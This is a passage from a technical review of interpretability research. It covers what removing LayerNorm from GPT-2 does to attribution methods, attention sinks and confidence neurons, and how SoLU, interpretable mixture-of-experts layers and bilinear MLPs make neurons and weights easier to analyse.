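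Part of what looks like self-repair comes from this rescaling. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived an equivalent formula (they use "direct effect" for what Baroni and colleagues call direct logit attribution). When they ablated a head, the change in the final scale accounted for a sizeable share of the compensation, possibly 30 percent. They had expected nearly all of it to come from later heads and MLPs.

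From a million tokens of The Pile, they took the 2 percent where one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M contributed most to the correct logit. Setting the head's output to zero shrank the final vector on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output shrank the vector on 99 percent of them, and replacing it with the output from unrelated text did so on 91 percent. Their tentative explanation is that a useful head often points the same way as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. For another head in that layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it. Only the final normalization comes after the last attention layer's output in Pythia, so it must have caused the increase. With a constant final scale, this kind of repair can't happen, and only later heads and MLPs can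 compensate for a removed head.

Baroni and colleagues measured the error of direct logit attribution for every attention head of GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The average absolute difference between the attribution and the direct effect was about 49 percent of the direct effect's average magnitude in the original model, 58 percent in the fine-tuned control and 0 in the edited model. The zero follows from the algebra once normalization is removed. Fine-tuning alone made the method somewhat less accurate, so the improvement in the edited model comes from the edit.

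Without normalization, direct logit attribution is exact only for a component's direct effect on the output. If a head copies information about Rome to the last position and a later MLP uses it to raise the logit for "Italy", the method attributes none of that increase to the head, with or without normalization.

### Attribution patching does not improve

Any nonlinearity between a patched activation and the output can make attribution patching inaccurate, and normalization seemed a likely cause. Baroni and colleagues quote Nanda, who introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, as calling LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Making a vector longer or shorter before RMSNorm leaves the result unchanged, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. In the example above, replacing (3, 4) with (−3, −4) changes the logit from 0.85 to −0.85, but the gradient at (3, 4)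 predicts no change.

They tested the suspicion on indirect object identification, a standard task in circuit research. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". They built 480 prompts with varied names, places and objects, and paired each one with counterparts that covered the possible orderings of the names. All prompts had the same length and the same name positions, so an activation from one prompt could replace the activation at the same position in another. They patched the whole residual stream before each block, where attribution patching performs especially badly in models with normalization. They compared the estimates from attribution patching with the results of real activation patching in GPT-2 Small, the fine-tuned control and the edited model.

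The three models gave very similar results. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues added up the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the edited model's total from the control's, so a positive difference would mean that removing normalization helped. The edited model was very slightly worse on average (−0.026), but the difference was small compared with the variation between layers (standard deviation 0.082).

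This may be partly because direct logit attribution holds the scale fixed, while a gradient can include the first-order change in scale caused by a patch. In the two-dimensional example, removing (0, 4) raises the logit by 0.57. The gradient at (3, 4) predicts a rise of 0.54, and direct logit attribution predicts 0. The gradient estimate is badly wrong only when the patch changes the vector a lot, as in the reversal above.

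Large patches also make gradient estimates inaccurate at the nonlinearities that the edited model still has. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 6, so the first gets a weight of 0.998. Softmax is almost flat there, with a slope of only 0.0025 per unit of score. If a patch lowers the difference by 8, the gradient estimate is that the weight will fall by 0.02. It actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, and the head now attends mostly to the other token. A similar error occurs when a patch switches on a GELU neuron. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two classes of failure in which attribution patching misses components that matter, and a nearly flat softmax is an obvious way for that to happen.

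Baroni and colleagues conclude that the method's limits probably come from these other nonlinearities. Their evidence supports this for the one task they tested, but they used only the smallest GPT-2 and replaced entire residual vectors. Patches to single heads or neurons are smaller, and the sources of error could contribute in different proportions. Errors from different sources can also partly cancel, so an unchanged total error doesn't prove that normalization contributed nothing.

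### The first token loses its long vector

In ordinary GPT-2 models, the first token of a text has a much longer residual vector than any other token. Baroni and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Medium on 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens. In both the original model and the fine-tuned control, the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600 at layer 3, nearly ten times the length of the other tokens' vectors. It shrinks again in the last few layers. The same growth happens at layer 2 in GPT-2 Small and between layers 7 and 13 in GPT-2 XL. In the edited GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first token's vector stays between about 300 and 500 throughout the network.

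Fine-tuning can't be the cause, since the first token's vector still grows to a length of 3,600 in the control. The auxiliary loss is a more likely cause because it targets this difference. But Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it, so the constant scale must be enough to produce the change. This makes sense because a constant doesn't correct a vector's length, so the next layer would get an input about seven times too large.

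Researchers have linked this long vector to attention sinks. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to put its weight somewhere, and many heads put it on the first token. Baroni and colleagues counted a head as having a sink if the first token received at least 30 percent of its attention. In the original GPT-2 Medium, 55.3 percent of heads had a sink (95 percent confidence interval 53.1 to 58.1), compared with 45.3 percent (42.0 to 48.5) in the edited model.

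The vector became about seven times shorter at its peak, but the share of heads with a sink fell by less than a fifth, so most sinks evidently don't depend on a long vector. In the original model, heads never receive the vector at its full length, because normalization comes first. The length could still matter indirectly. If a layer adds a vector of length 100 to one of length 3,600, the direction hardly changes, so later heads can find the first token in almost the same direction. The edited model would need another way to keep the first token recognizable, and the position encoding is one candidate. The drop of ten percentage points is measured against the original model instead of the control, so if fine-tuning also reduces sinks, the edit's own effect is smaller than that.

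### Neurons that work through the final scale

In the example with the vector (3, 4), the component (0, 4) lowered a logit without adding anything along the direction that determines the logit. GPT-2 has neurons, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, that do much the same to all logits at once. Entropy, measured in nats, is higher when a model spreads its probability more widely over the possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

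Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen of the 768 directions, which together they call an effective null space, have almost no effect on any logit. The confidence neurons are in the last MLP and write almost entirely to this space. Their output makes the final vector longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink by the same factor. For example, if a token has a logit of 2 and the only other token has a logit of 0, the first token has a probability of 0.88. If the neurons double the length of the vector, the logits become 1 and 0 and the probability drops to 0.73. The same token is still the most likely, but the entropy has risen from 0.37 to 0.58 nats.

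To test this, Stolfo and colleagues studied six suspected confidence neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss on 25,600 tokens, both normally and with the final normalization scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons, but it removed much of the confidence neurons' effect, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. Direct logit attribution also holds the scale fixed, so it would have missed much of these neurons' effect.

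The neurons hedge against confident errors. One of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, slightly raises the loss when the model's top prediction is right, but prevents a very high loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one text it was active after "Mes", where the model strongly but wrongly predicted "otherapy". The neuron also raises entropy in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 random sequences of 100 tokens and repeated each one, so that the model could predict the second copy from the first. When they stopped the neuron from exceeding its average activation on the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70 percent. The neuron's activation rises on the second copy because of induction heads, which are attention heads that find the earlier copy and predict the token that followed. Switching off three of these heads brought the activation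 back close to its level on the first copy.

In a model with a constant final scale, these neurons stop working, because lengthening the vector no longer shrinks the logits and the directions they write to hardly affect the logits directly. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this in GPT-2 Medium. They found the same top three confidence neurons in the original, control and edited versions, and replaced their activations with averages on 1,000 sequences. In the original, replacing all three at once lowered the entropy by over 3 percent but changed the loss by only 0.1 percent. The effects were smaller in the control, and in the edited model neither quantity changed.

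In the edited model, the confidence neurons still have unusually large output weights and still write mostly to the null space. An analyst who identified them from weights alone would wrongly assume that they work. Fine-tuning slightly shrank the null space in GPT-2 Small and Medium, by nearly the same amount in the control and the edited model. That shrinkage could explain why the neurons are weaker in the control, although Baroni and colleagues say this needs more work.

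Confidence neurons also differ between models. The top three together lower confidence in GPT-2 Small but raise it in GPT-2 XL, where their effect on entropy is about a tenth as large. Stolfo and colleagues found confidence neurons in models with up to 7 billion weights, including Llama 2 and Gemma. But *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that in Llama-3-8B their output weights are smaller than those of other neurons. Baroni and colleagues' selection rule favours large output weights, so it could miss confidence neurons in newer models.

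### Why the edited models are overconfident

A model is overconfident if its predictions come true less often than its probabilities imply. The expected calibration error measures the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy. If a model gives its top tokens a probability of 0.70 on average and those tokens are correct 66 percent of the time, the gap is 0.04.

Baroni and colleagues found that the average entropy of GPT-2 Medium fell from 2.86 nats in the original model to 2.53 in the edited one, while the calibration error rose to 0.034. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, gives the original model's calibration error as 0.0019, with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Because 0.0019 lies outside that interval, it is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, which is also close to the 0.022 they report for GPT-2 XL. With that correction, the calibration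 error rose by a factor of about 1.8.

This comparison is again with the original model, not the control. For GPT-2 XL, Baroni and colleagues also report figures for the control, measured on 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The fourth column, added here, gives the difference between loss and entropy. This difference roughly measures overconfidence, because loss and entropy would be equal on average if the model's probabilities matched the true frequencies.

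| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Entropy | Loss minus entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.146 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.182 | 0.022 |
| Edited | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.187 | 0.025 |

The edited XL model has lower entropy than the original, which Baroni and colleagues describe as greater confidence, but the control's entropy is lower still. By the measure in the fourth column, fine-tuning accounts for 0.036 of the increase in overconfidence and the edit for only 0.005. The edit raises the calibration error by only 0.003, and fine-tuning does not raise it. Baroni and colleagues write that all their edited models are significantly overconfident, but for XL that overstates the effect of removing normalization.

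In the smaller models, the lost confidence neurons explain part of the change. Averaging out the top three in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers its entropy by a little over 3 percent, or about 0.09 nats, while the edited model's entropy is 0.33 nats lower. Other neurons of the same kind may also contribute, and fine-tuning probably does. Baroni and colleagues tested this more directly in GPT-2 Small by averaging out the top three neurons in the control. Its entropy then matched the edited model's, at about 2.785 nats, but its loss still differed by about 0.06 nats. Since the edited model has the higher loss on this kind of text, it is as confident as the control without these neurons but less accurate, so losing them can't be the only reason for its overconfidence.

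Baroni and colleagues suggest that, without normalization, attention heads and MLPs receive inputs of more variable size and may have become worse at representing uncertainty. The overconfidence could also come from the "logit chasing" that Kanavalau and colleagues describe, in which final vectors grow because that lowers the loss on correct predictions. Longer vectors also raise the loss on wrong predictions, so the two effects should roughly balance on the training text. On other text the model is wrong more often, and the same long vectors make it overconfident. The auxiliary loss doesn't prevent this, but TaperNorm's penalty should, so comparing the calibration of the two sets of models would help test this explanation. In April 2026, the conference slides for *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* still listed the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

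A model without normalization can still lower its confidence in other ways. Stolfo and colleagues also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. When a model is unsure, its predictions tend to move toward the overall token frequencies, and these neurons help control how far. Both GPT-2 Small and Pythia have them. They change the logits directly, so they still work when the final scale is constant.

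## Replacing the activation function in the MLP layers

Removing normalization from GPT-2 did not make attribution patching more accurate, and the activation function in the MLPs is one of the nonlinearities that remained. Researchers have replaced this function for two reasons. Some want each neuron to have a single meaning, so they use functions that make neurons compete or that leave most of them at zero. Others want to work out what a layer does from its weights alone, so they drop the function and multiply pairs of inputs instead. An analyst can then decompose the layer without examining its neurons.

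### Softmax Linear Units

GELU treats each neuron separately. Its output is close to $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, where $x$ is the neuron's input and the sigmoid is a smooth switch between 0 and 1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the neurons of the layer:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The softmax weights add up to 1, so a neuron with a large input reduces the weights of the others. Four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1) get weights of 0.476, 0.024, 0.476 and 0.024, and multiplying each input by its weight gives outputs of about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). GELU would have given 0.84 for each of the two small inputs.

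SoLU also weakens anything spread over several neurons. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU turns the first into (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A concept that occupies a single neuron therefore keeps nearly all its strength, while one spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This creates pressure during training to align concepts with individual neurons.

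In preliminary experiments, SoLU made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Adding an extra LayerNorm right after the activation function removed this penalty. Elhage and colleagues then trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, from 10 million to 50 billion weights. Each SoLU model did as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, so their losses usually differed by about 0.01 nats or less. On other tests, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no overall trend. SoLU slowed training by less than 1 percent.

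To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues rated 660 neurons by hand. The raters were some of the authors, who did not know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they saw about 20 passages that activated it strongly and had one to two minutes to look for a rule, such as "any phrase relating to music". A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations.

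In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35 percent of the ordinary ones. At 64 layers, the largest size, the figures were 42 and 33 percent. With 60 neurons from each model, that is 25 against 20, a difference that chance could easily produce. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognize in two minutes, or that SoLU has less effect in very deep networks. They also rated a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so some of the improvement comes from the LayerNorm.

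The SoLU models let researchers begin to interpret MLP layers that had been hard to analyze. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found a neuron that responds to base64, an encoding that represents data as mixed-case letters and digits. They checked this by multiplying the neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix. As expected, the neuron raises the logits of mixed-case fragments and lowers those of common English words.

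In larger models, many early neurons assemble tokens into meaningful units. One responds to the end of "Trend|ing", and three others respond to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the earliest MLP layers of ordinary models, despite considerable effort. Neurons in the middle layers represent more abstract ideas, such as numbers that count people. Late neurons break words up again. One is active on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "stragglers".

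### What the extra LayerNorm lets back in

The denominator in the SoLU formula is the same number for every neuron in the layer. LayerNorm removes any such common factor, so it cancels the denominator:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}(x \odot e^x)$$

A model trained with $x \odot e^x$ and a LayerNorm would therefore make exactly the same predictions. Large inputs still dominate small ones, as in (4, 1, 4, 1), but the LayerNorm largely removes the penalty for spreading a concept over several neurons. Suppose eight neurons have inputs (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). SoLU reduces the four ones to 0.18, and LayerNorm then turns the eight values into (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1). An analyst who looks at the activations before the LayerNorm, as Elhage and colleagues did, may ignore the four weak values, even though the LayerNorm scales them back up to 1 before they reach the next matrix.

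Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models contain two kinds of concepts. Some line up with single neurons and dominate whenever they are present. The rest are spread over many neurons and have a large effect only when no aligned concept is present, because LayerNorm then scales them up. To look for evidence of this, one researcher on the team chose a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts, and sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, particularly where the neuron was only weakly active. This was an informal check of one neuron, and the sorting was not blinded.

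If the suspicion is right, SoLU makes some concepts easier to find and others harder to find than in an ordinary model. An analyst could then explain every visible neuron and wrongly conclude that nothing was missing. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they understood many more neurons than before. They also took the result as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since performance fell when the function suppressed spread-out concepts and recovered when the LayerNorm restored them. That inference is uncertain, because an extra LayerNorm could also improve performance by making training more stable. They had originally added it for that reason.

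They later became more pessimistic about their rating method. The strongest activations show only whether a neuron has one meaning when it is highly active. A function that pushes a neuron's other meanings into its weak activations will score well on such a test, and SoLU seems to do this.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that graphs the token sequences a SoLU neuron responds to, but notes that the method is of limited use because few models use SoLU. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) considers it unsettled whether single-meaning neurons reduce performance in general. It cites one group that improved models by discouraging such neurons and another that found more of them in more capable models.

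### Wide layers with few active neurons

If neurons take on several meanings because there are too few of them, then neurons in a wider layer should each have fewer meanings. Elhage and colleagues had seen hints of this when a neuron that responded to hexadecimal text in a small model seemed to split into separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger model. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with chess, where the board position provides a known set of concepts to look for.

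They trained 8-layer models to predict the next character in written records of games. For each property of the position, they found the neuron that detected it best and computed its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. A model's coverage is the average of these scores over all properties. A model with an MLP 16 times as wide as its residual stream reached a coverage of 0.53. They compared it with a model whose MLP had the usual width, 4 times the residual stream, plus a sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a long learned list. This combination had about as many weights in total but reached only 0.45.

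Very wide layers are expensive if every neuron has to process every token. A mixture-of-experts layer avoids this by dividing its neurons among several small MLPs, called experts, and using a router to choose a few experts for each token. If $z^{(j)}$ contains the activations of expert $j$, $W^{(j)}$ is its output matrix and $\omega_j$ is the weight the router gives it, the layer's output is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_j \omega_j W^{(j)} z^{(j)}$$

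Placing the experts' output matrices side by side and joining their scaled activations into one long vector turns the mixture-of-experts layer into a single wide MLP. In the chess models, the 8 experts have 2,048 neurons each, so the combined layer has 16,384 neurons. The router chooses only two experts per token, so at most 4,096 neurons are active at once.

Yang and colleagues call their version MoE-X and made two changes. They used ReLU inside the experts, which cut the average number of nonzero activations per token from about 4,091 to 166. They also made the router prefer the experts that would have the fewest active neurons. Counting those neurons directly would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number instead. If an expert has $D$ neurons and their inputs are roughly normally distributed with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$, the expected number of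 active neurons is

$$D \cdot \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The router can calculate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ cheaply from the averages and variances of the expert's weights.

The table gives the chess results. Reconstruction measures how well one can recover the whole board from the neurons.

| Chess model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
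|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary MLP, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Ordinary MLP, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

MoE-X has the best interpretability scores and a slightly lower loss than the GELU model. But nearly all the improvement in coverage comes from using a mixture of experts, since the standard mixture-of-experts design reaches 0.424. Most of the further improvement in reconstruction comes from ReLU, which raises the score to 0.829 with an ordinary router. The special router adds only 0.011. In the ordinary MLP, ReLU lowered both scores, although sparser activations had usually improved coverage in an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

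The comparison also favours the expert models. Yang and colleagues matched the models on the number of weights used per token, so the expert models had four times as many neurons in total. Coverage takes the best neuron for each property, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a good match even if the typical neuron is no clearer.

SoLU scored below GELU on both measures. This does not necessarily contradict the human ratings from 2022, because the raters saw only passages that activated a neuron. They could not tell how often the neuron failed to respond to its supposed concept, whereas such failures lower an F1 score.

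Yang and colleagues also trained language models on web text. On OpenWebText, MoE-X had a slightly higher loss than a standard mixture of experts at the smaller size (2.97 nats against 2.91) and a slightly lower one at the next size up (2.69 against 2.74). These losses are converted from the perplexities they report. MoE-X also had a lower loss than models of GPT-2's design, which scored 3.13 at the smaller size and 2.84 at the larger. That is unsurprising, because the smaller MoE-X uses 180 million weights per token against GPT-2 Small's 124 million and stores many more.

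To test interpretability, they had a Llama model write a short explanation for each of 1,000 randomly chosen neurons and then use it to predict which other passages would activate the neuron. The passages covered the whole range of activation strengths, which avoids the main weakness of the SoLU ratings. The smaller MoE-X did about as well on this test as GPT-2 Small with a sparse autoencoder, and the larger one did better. MoE-X's neurons are also part of the model's computation, an advantage the test does not measure. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, and running GPT-2 Small on the approximation raised its loss by 0.33 nats.

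In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out that expert designs like this one are sensitive to uneven routing, in which some experts get too little training. They also caution that sparse activations do not guarantee clear meanings, and that most designs of this kind have been tried only at small or moderate sizes.

### Bilinear layers

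Llama and many other recent models use a gated MLP. It has two input matrices, $W$ and $V$, and multiplies their outputs neuron by neuron after applying an activation function $\sigma$ to one of them:

$$\text{GLU}(x) = P\,\big[(Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)\big]$$

SwiGLU, the common version of a gated MLP layer, computes $P[\sigma(Wx) \odot (Vx)]$, where $P$ is the output matrix and $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to GELU. A bilinear layer leaves out $\sigma$ and computes $P[(Wx) \odot (Vx)]$. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers to extend the mathematics of transformer circuits from models without MLPs to whole transformers.

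The layer is not linear, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but multiplication is the only nonlinear step. To see what this makes possible, choose a direction $u$ in the output, such as the direction that raises the logit of "Italy". Write $w_a$ and $v_a$ for the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to neuron $a$, and $c_a$ for the effect of that neuron along $u$, which is entry $a$ of $P^\top u$. The output along $u$ is then

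$$\sum_a c_a\,(w_a \cdot x)(v_a \cdot x) = x^\top B\,x, \qquad B = \sum_a c_a\, w_a v_a^\top$$

The matrix $B$ contains two weights for each pair of distinct input coordinates, one for each order, and only their sum affects $x^\top B x$. We can therefore replace $B$ with its symmetric part, $Q = \frac{1}{2}(B + B^\top)$. The remainder, $A = \frac{1}{2}(B - B^\top)$, satisfies $A^\top = -A$. The number $x^\top A x$ equals its own transpose, which is $-x^\top A x$, so it must be zero.

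Every symmetric matrix has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ of length 1, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Written in terms of these, the output becomes

$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i \cdot x)^2$$

The layer takes the dot product of the input with each pattern $e_i$, squares it, and sums the squares with weights $\lambda_i$. Each term involves only one pattern, so an analyst can study the patterns one at a time.

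The simplest case is a layer with one neuron that multiplies two inputs, $x_1 x_2$. Here $w = (1, 0)$, $v = (0, 1)$ and

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue ½, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, with eigenvalue −½. Therefore

$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

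If the inputs are 3 and 1, the first term is 4 and the second is 1, so their difference is 3. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, the product acts as an AND gate. With one input on, both terms are ¼ and cancel. With both on, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Unlike in a ReLU layer, one matrix per output direction covers every input, whichever neurons are active. For a residual stream with 768 coordinates, that matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, too many to read, but its eigenvalues rank the input patterns (its eigenvectors) by importance. If only a few eigenvalues are large, the layer is approximately low-rank for that output, and a few patterns account for most of what it does. An RMSNorm before the layer doesn't change this ranking, because dividing the input $x$ by its root mean square $r$ divides every pattern's contribution by $r^2$.

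Because of the squares, a layer without bias terms can only give the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Adding biases to $Wx$ and $Vx$ introduces linear and constant terms, which an analyst can handle with the same algebra by appending a coordinate to $x$ that always equals 1.

### Patterns in image classifiers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, first applied this method to small image classifiers with a single bilinear layer. They decomposed the matrix for each class's output direction into eigenvectors, which are easy to inspect because one can project them back onto the pixels and view them as images.

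For handwritten digits, the patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues look like strokes of the digit or a whole typical example. Two of the top patterns for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke at slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Patterns with negative eigenvalues count as evidence against a class. For the digit 5, one such pattern is an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. For pictures of clothing, the patterns mostly detect edges, such as the sides of the gap between trouser legs.

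Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were sizable. When Pearce and colleagues kept just a handful of eigenvectors per digit, accuracy fell by about 0.01 percent. The patterns were also fairly stable. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions).

Some of the models had learned patterns that focused on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images made the patterns look more like digits. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier workshop paper on the same technique, also reports that training with noise made the patterns easier to interpret.

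Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle from a public interpretability challenge, in which a classifier had been trained on a secret rule. The classifier answers "true" if an image resembles one particular picture of a 1, or that picture with black and white reversed. Earlier solvers had needed the dataset, a hint and several methods. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task, and the only eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue showed the target picture. One eigenvector is enough because the model squares the image's dot product with it, so an image and its reverse both give a large value. Their method cannot analyze the original network because it has a different architecture.

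To test whether the patterns cause the model's decisions, Pearce and colleagues used them to design attacks. For a chosen pattern, they calculated a mask that activates it strongly without affecting the other top patterns, and added the mask to test images. Calculating the mask required no training and no runs of the model. The masks made the classifier mistake other digits for the intended one, and accuracy fell much further than with masks of the same pixels in random order. In a model trained without noise, masks confined to the outer edge of the image also worked, which confirms that the model was using those stray pixels.

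### Interactions in small language models

Directions in the middle of a language model have no obvious interpretation as images, so Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the bilinear layers and started their analysis from the directions the autoencoders found, called features. The bilinear layers' weights then give how strongly any two input features interact to produce a given output feature.

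The main example comes from a 6-layer model with 33 million weights, trained on TinyStories. A feature in its fourth layer raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe" after a negation. The strongest interactions that produce it pair a feature for "not" or "never" with features that would otherwise predict negative words. Neither kind has much effect alone. This is the AND gate from the two-input example, and the eigenvalues match that pattern closely, with one at 0.62, one at −0.66, and the rest much smaller. A sentiment feature by itself activates both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When a negation is also present, the positive term outweighs the negative one.

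Pearce and colleagues chose this circuit because it was clear. Their evidence that two eigenvectors are enough to describe it is a correlation of 0.66 between the output computed from those two and the feature's actual activation, rising to 0.76 for large activations. They did not switch the circuit off to see whether the model stopped handling negation, so the paper's only causal evidence comes from the image classifiers.

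They then measured how low-rank the layers were in general, using this model and two others with 162 and 335 million weights, trained on web text. At positions where a feature was active, the estimate from a single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. This is a strong result for so few eigenvectors, but a correlation of 0.75 leaves 44 percent of the variation unexplained. The estimates were also generally worse where the feature was inactive.

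The result also depends on how long the sparse autoencoder is trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained a series of autoencoders on the same layer, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59 as training time increased 16-fold. The autoencoders' error in reconstructing the layer's activations fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. A researcher who stopped training early could therefore conclude that the layer is not low-rank.

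Using autoencoders weakens the claim that a layer can be read from its weights alone, because an autoencoder learns its features from text. For the digit classifier, Pearce and colleagues found useful output directions without any data by applying a singular value decomposition to the weights of the whole layer. The most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. They have not shown that this method works in a deep language model.

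Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to each other, even when the concepts in a network are not. If an output depends on many overlapping concepts, each eigenvector may be a mixture of several. Pearce and colleagues expect this to be a problem for outputs with many large eigenvalues. In related work, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses quadratic functions to find curved, low-dimensional structures in a language model's activations, rather than isolated directions, and reads their shapes from the autoencoder's weights.

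Comparing weights can also reveal differences between networks that a test set can't. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, developed a measure of how similar two networks are as functions, calculated from their weights. Many choices of $W$ and $V$ give the same symmetric matrices, and therefore identical behaviour, so the measure compares the symmetric parts instead of the raw weights. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Measures based on the model's outputs on clean images did not detect this backdoor, but the comparison of weights did, and traced it to the class 9. The measure works only for networks built from bilinear or similar polynomial parts, including a form of attention without softmax.

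*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) identifies only a handful of recent works that analyze networks through this kind of multiplicative structure. Most experiments so far use small models that the researchers built themselves.

### The loss of bilinear layers compared with SwiGLU

Noam Shazeer, who introduced SwiGLU in 2020, found that bilinear layers outperform ordinary ReLU layers in language models and come close to SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison in 6-layer TinyStories models with about 30 million weights. The table also includes ReGLU, a gated layer with ReLU as its activation function. All figures are losses in nats.

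| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of training data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same data, the bilinear model's loss is 0.016 nats higher than the SwiGLU model's, and SwiGLU needs 6 percent fewer passes through the data to reach the same loss. The gap almost disappears when both train for the same amount of time, because each step is faster without an activation function. A more efficient implementation of SwiGLU could shrink this speed advantage.

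Results from a larger model are similar. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* describes language models with 500 million weights in which bilinear layers replace the MLPs and a related multiplication replaces softmax in attention. They needed about 4 percent more data to match the loss of the standard design. With several caveats, the author puts the likely range between 15 percent worse and 10 percent better.

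Training from scratch isn't the only option, because SwiGLU can turn into a bilinear layer gradually. Its activation function is

$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = z \cdot \text{sigmoid}(\beta z)$$

with $\beta = 1$ in most models. At $\beta = 0$ the sigmoid is always ½ and the function is simply $z/2$, a constant factor that the weights can absorb. Pearce and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights whose developers had trained it on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered $\beta$ steadily to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text and then trained for another 280 million. As a fine-tuned control, they trained a second copy on the same text and left $\beta$ unchanged.

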